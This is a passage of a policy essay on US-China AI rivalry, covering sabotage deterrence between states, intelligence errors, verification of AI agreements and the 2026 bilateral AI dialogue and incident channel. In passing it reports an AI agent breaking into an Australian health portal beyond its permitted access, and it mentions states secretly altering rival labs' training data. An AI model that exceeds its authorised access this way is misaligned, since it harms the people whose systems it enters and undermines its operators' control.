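Mistakes would also be common if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that 1 in 20 large Chinese projects is dangerous, and that analysts identify 80% of those but wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. About 70% of the attacks would then hit harmless projects, and 10 dangerous projects would continue undetected.

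Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to provide much of the necessary information. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's project and report only whether it complied with agreed limits, which would protect the rival's secrets. These inspections would reduce false alarms, but the rival would have to let the inspecting system in and trust it, so the arrangement would depend on an agreement as much as on the threat of sabotage.

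Sabotage can lead to escalation even when the intelligence behind it is right, because the victim may retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that the proposal treats physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to make this order of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These precautions are sensible but would not help much with misattribution. For example, a Chinese lab that lost three months of work to an ordinary bug might wrongly blame American hackers.

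A state could also hide or harden its project. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that moving data centres underground would be very expensive and add years to construction, which would give rivals time to notice. This argument is more convincing for a purpose-built site than for a lab that rents chips in several ordinary data centres abroad, as Chinese developers have been able to do.

*Against racing to AGI* suggests that covert sabotage may become almost impossible if AI makes monitoring inside labs much better. The only remaining threat would then be a missile attack. The paper considers this situation dangerously unstable, since a country would have to choose between accepting its rival's project and risking a war.

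If American labs followed the NSA's guidance under section 6601 well, China would find it harder to observe or disrupt them, and MAIM would no longer be mutual. Congress could not sensibly leave the labs exposed to preserve the balance, because criminals and spies could use the same gaps to steal model weights. MAIM is therefore more useful as a warning of how states might behave than as a plan for an agency.

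### Whether one body should both protect and attack

The NSA already defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and there are good reasons for a single agency to do both kinds of work for AI. People who have secretly altered a foreign lab's training data would know which checks an American lab should add. Few people have these skills, and two separate agencies would have to compete for them.

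A body that both assessed foreign models and prepared to sabotage them would have a reason to keep secret any flaws those models shared with domestic ones. Its analysts could also lose their objectivity. A team that had spent a year learning how to disable a Chinese model would have a reason to describe it as dangerous, because otherwise the work would have been wasted. Chinese officials would also be unlikely to discuss an accident with the people who might have caused it.

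The best compromise is to share knowledge but assign the duties to separate groups. Staff who look for weaknesses abroad, as Harrigan's cell would, could pass attack methods to defenders under a rule that favours fixing American systems. A civilian body such as CAISI could publish comparisons and deal with foreign institutes. Analysts with no part in planning attacks should judge how dangerous a foreign project is.

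Section 707 of S. 4615, the intelligence bill that the Senate committee approved in May, would address a related danger, that AI used by the intelligence agencies could start a confrontation nobody wanted. IARPA, which funds research for the agencies, would have 90 days from enactment to begin studying this danger, if Congress provided the money. Its researchers would examine cases such as automated sorting of satellite images, failures to consider other explanations, and decisions made too quickly for independent checks. They would simulate some of these cases to find where miscalculation was most likely, then look for remedies.

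For example, an AI program might label a new Chinese data centre as a military site because it resembles military sites in older photographs. An analyst with ten minutes to decide might accept the label, and an official might then threaten China over an ordinary commercial building. The section does not list mistaken estimates of a foreign lab's progress among its cases. IARPA's director could and should add them, because a false report that a rival was about to reach superintelligence would put leaders under great pressure to act fast.

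### How assessment could support agreements

Two rival states can trust each other's promises about AI more if each can detect when the other breaks one. Analysts could check compliance with the same methods they use to estimate a rival's progress, but some promises are much easier to check than others.

| Possible promise | How the other country could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before releasing them | Repeat some tests on the released model | Models that the lab keeps for itself or the state |
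| Report serious incidents | Compare reports with intrusions found on its own networks | Incidents that neither side noticed |
| Limit the size of training runs | Track chips, power use and data centres, or send inspectors | Training on rented chips in other countries |
| Keep people in charge of major military operations | Inspect command software and procedures | Changes made after the inspectors leave |

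The last promise would be the hardest to verify, because few armies would show a rival how they make decisions in wartime.

Chinese commentators also see a need for common rules. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that China and the United States must first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It adds that without incident reports, nobody can build up the record of cases needed to learn how the risks develop. This is a good case for starting with reports, which require less trust than inspections.

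The DNI's assessments under section 709 of S. 4615 would have to describe how the agencies would check compliance with an export licence, but not how they would check compliance with an AI agreement with a foreign government. Congress should add that requirement, because a president deciding whether to sign needs to know whether anyone could catch the other side cheating. The 90-day wait would also apply to agreements, and Congress should allow a shorter one in an emergency. If an AI accident disrupted both countries' banks, 90 days would be too long to wait before agreeing on how to prevent another.

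### The talks between the United States and China

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that during Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the continuing dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term.

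The Greek technology outlet InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. These dangers would harm both countries, so their governments can discuss them more easily than the balance of power between the two.

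Progress since then has been slow. On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

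VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after Trump and Xi's meeting included their agreement to keep humans in control of military AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi and President Biden made a narrower commitment in 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

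There is no public evidence that the two countries have exchanged test results or incident reports. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing testing methods is less sensitive than revealing what a particular model can do. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on November 27, but it is unclear whether it did.

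Paul Triolo, the China technology specialist, told VOA that the agreement lacked several things an incident channel would need. Each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be one trigger. Chan expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

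The United States does not yet meet Triolo's first condition. The two Senate bills on incident reporting are still proposals, and they would cover only certain Pentagon suppliers. OpenAI took weeks to discover its agent's break-in at the Australian health portal. If the same agent had broken into a Chinese ministry's network, Chinese investigators might have discovered the break-in before OpenAI did, and the American officials they called would have known nothing about it.

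Even a well-informed official would have trouble proving that a break-in was an accident. The Straits Times reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, doubts that either government has a clear way to assure the other that it is not under deliberate attack. The company's logs might help, since they would show the instructions it gave the agent. But logs can reveal how a lab works and how to attack it, and a government that had ordered the break-in could forge them. The two countries could agree now on which records to share and have technical staff practise with an invented incident.

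Being part of the trade talks gives the dialogue senior leaders and regular meetings, but also exposes it to trade disputes. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against new American chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and that the trade truce expires in January. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could protect the incident channel by giving it its own staff and keeping it open during disputes over tariffs and chips.
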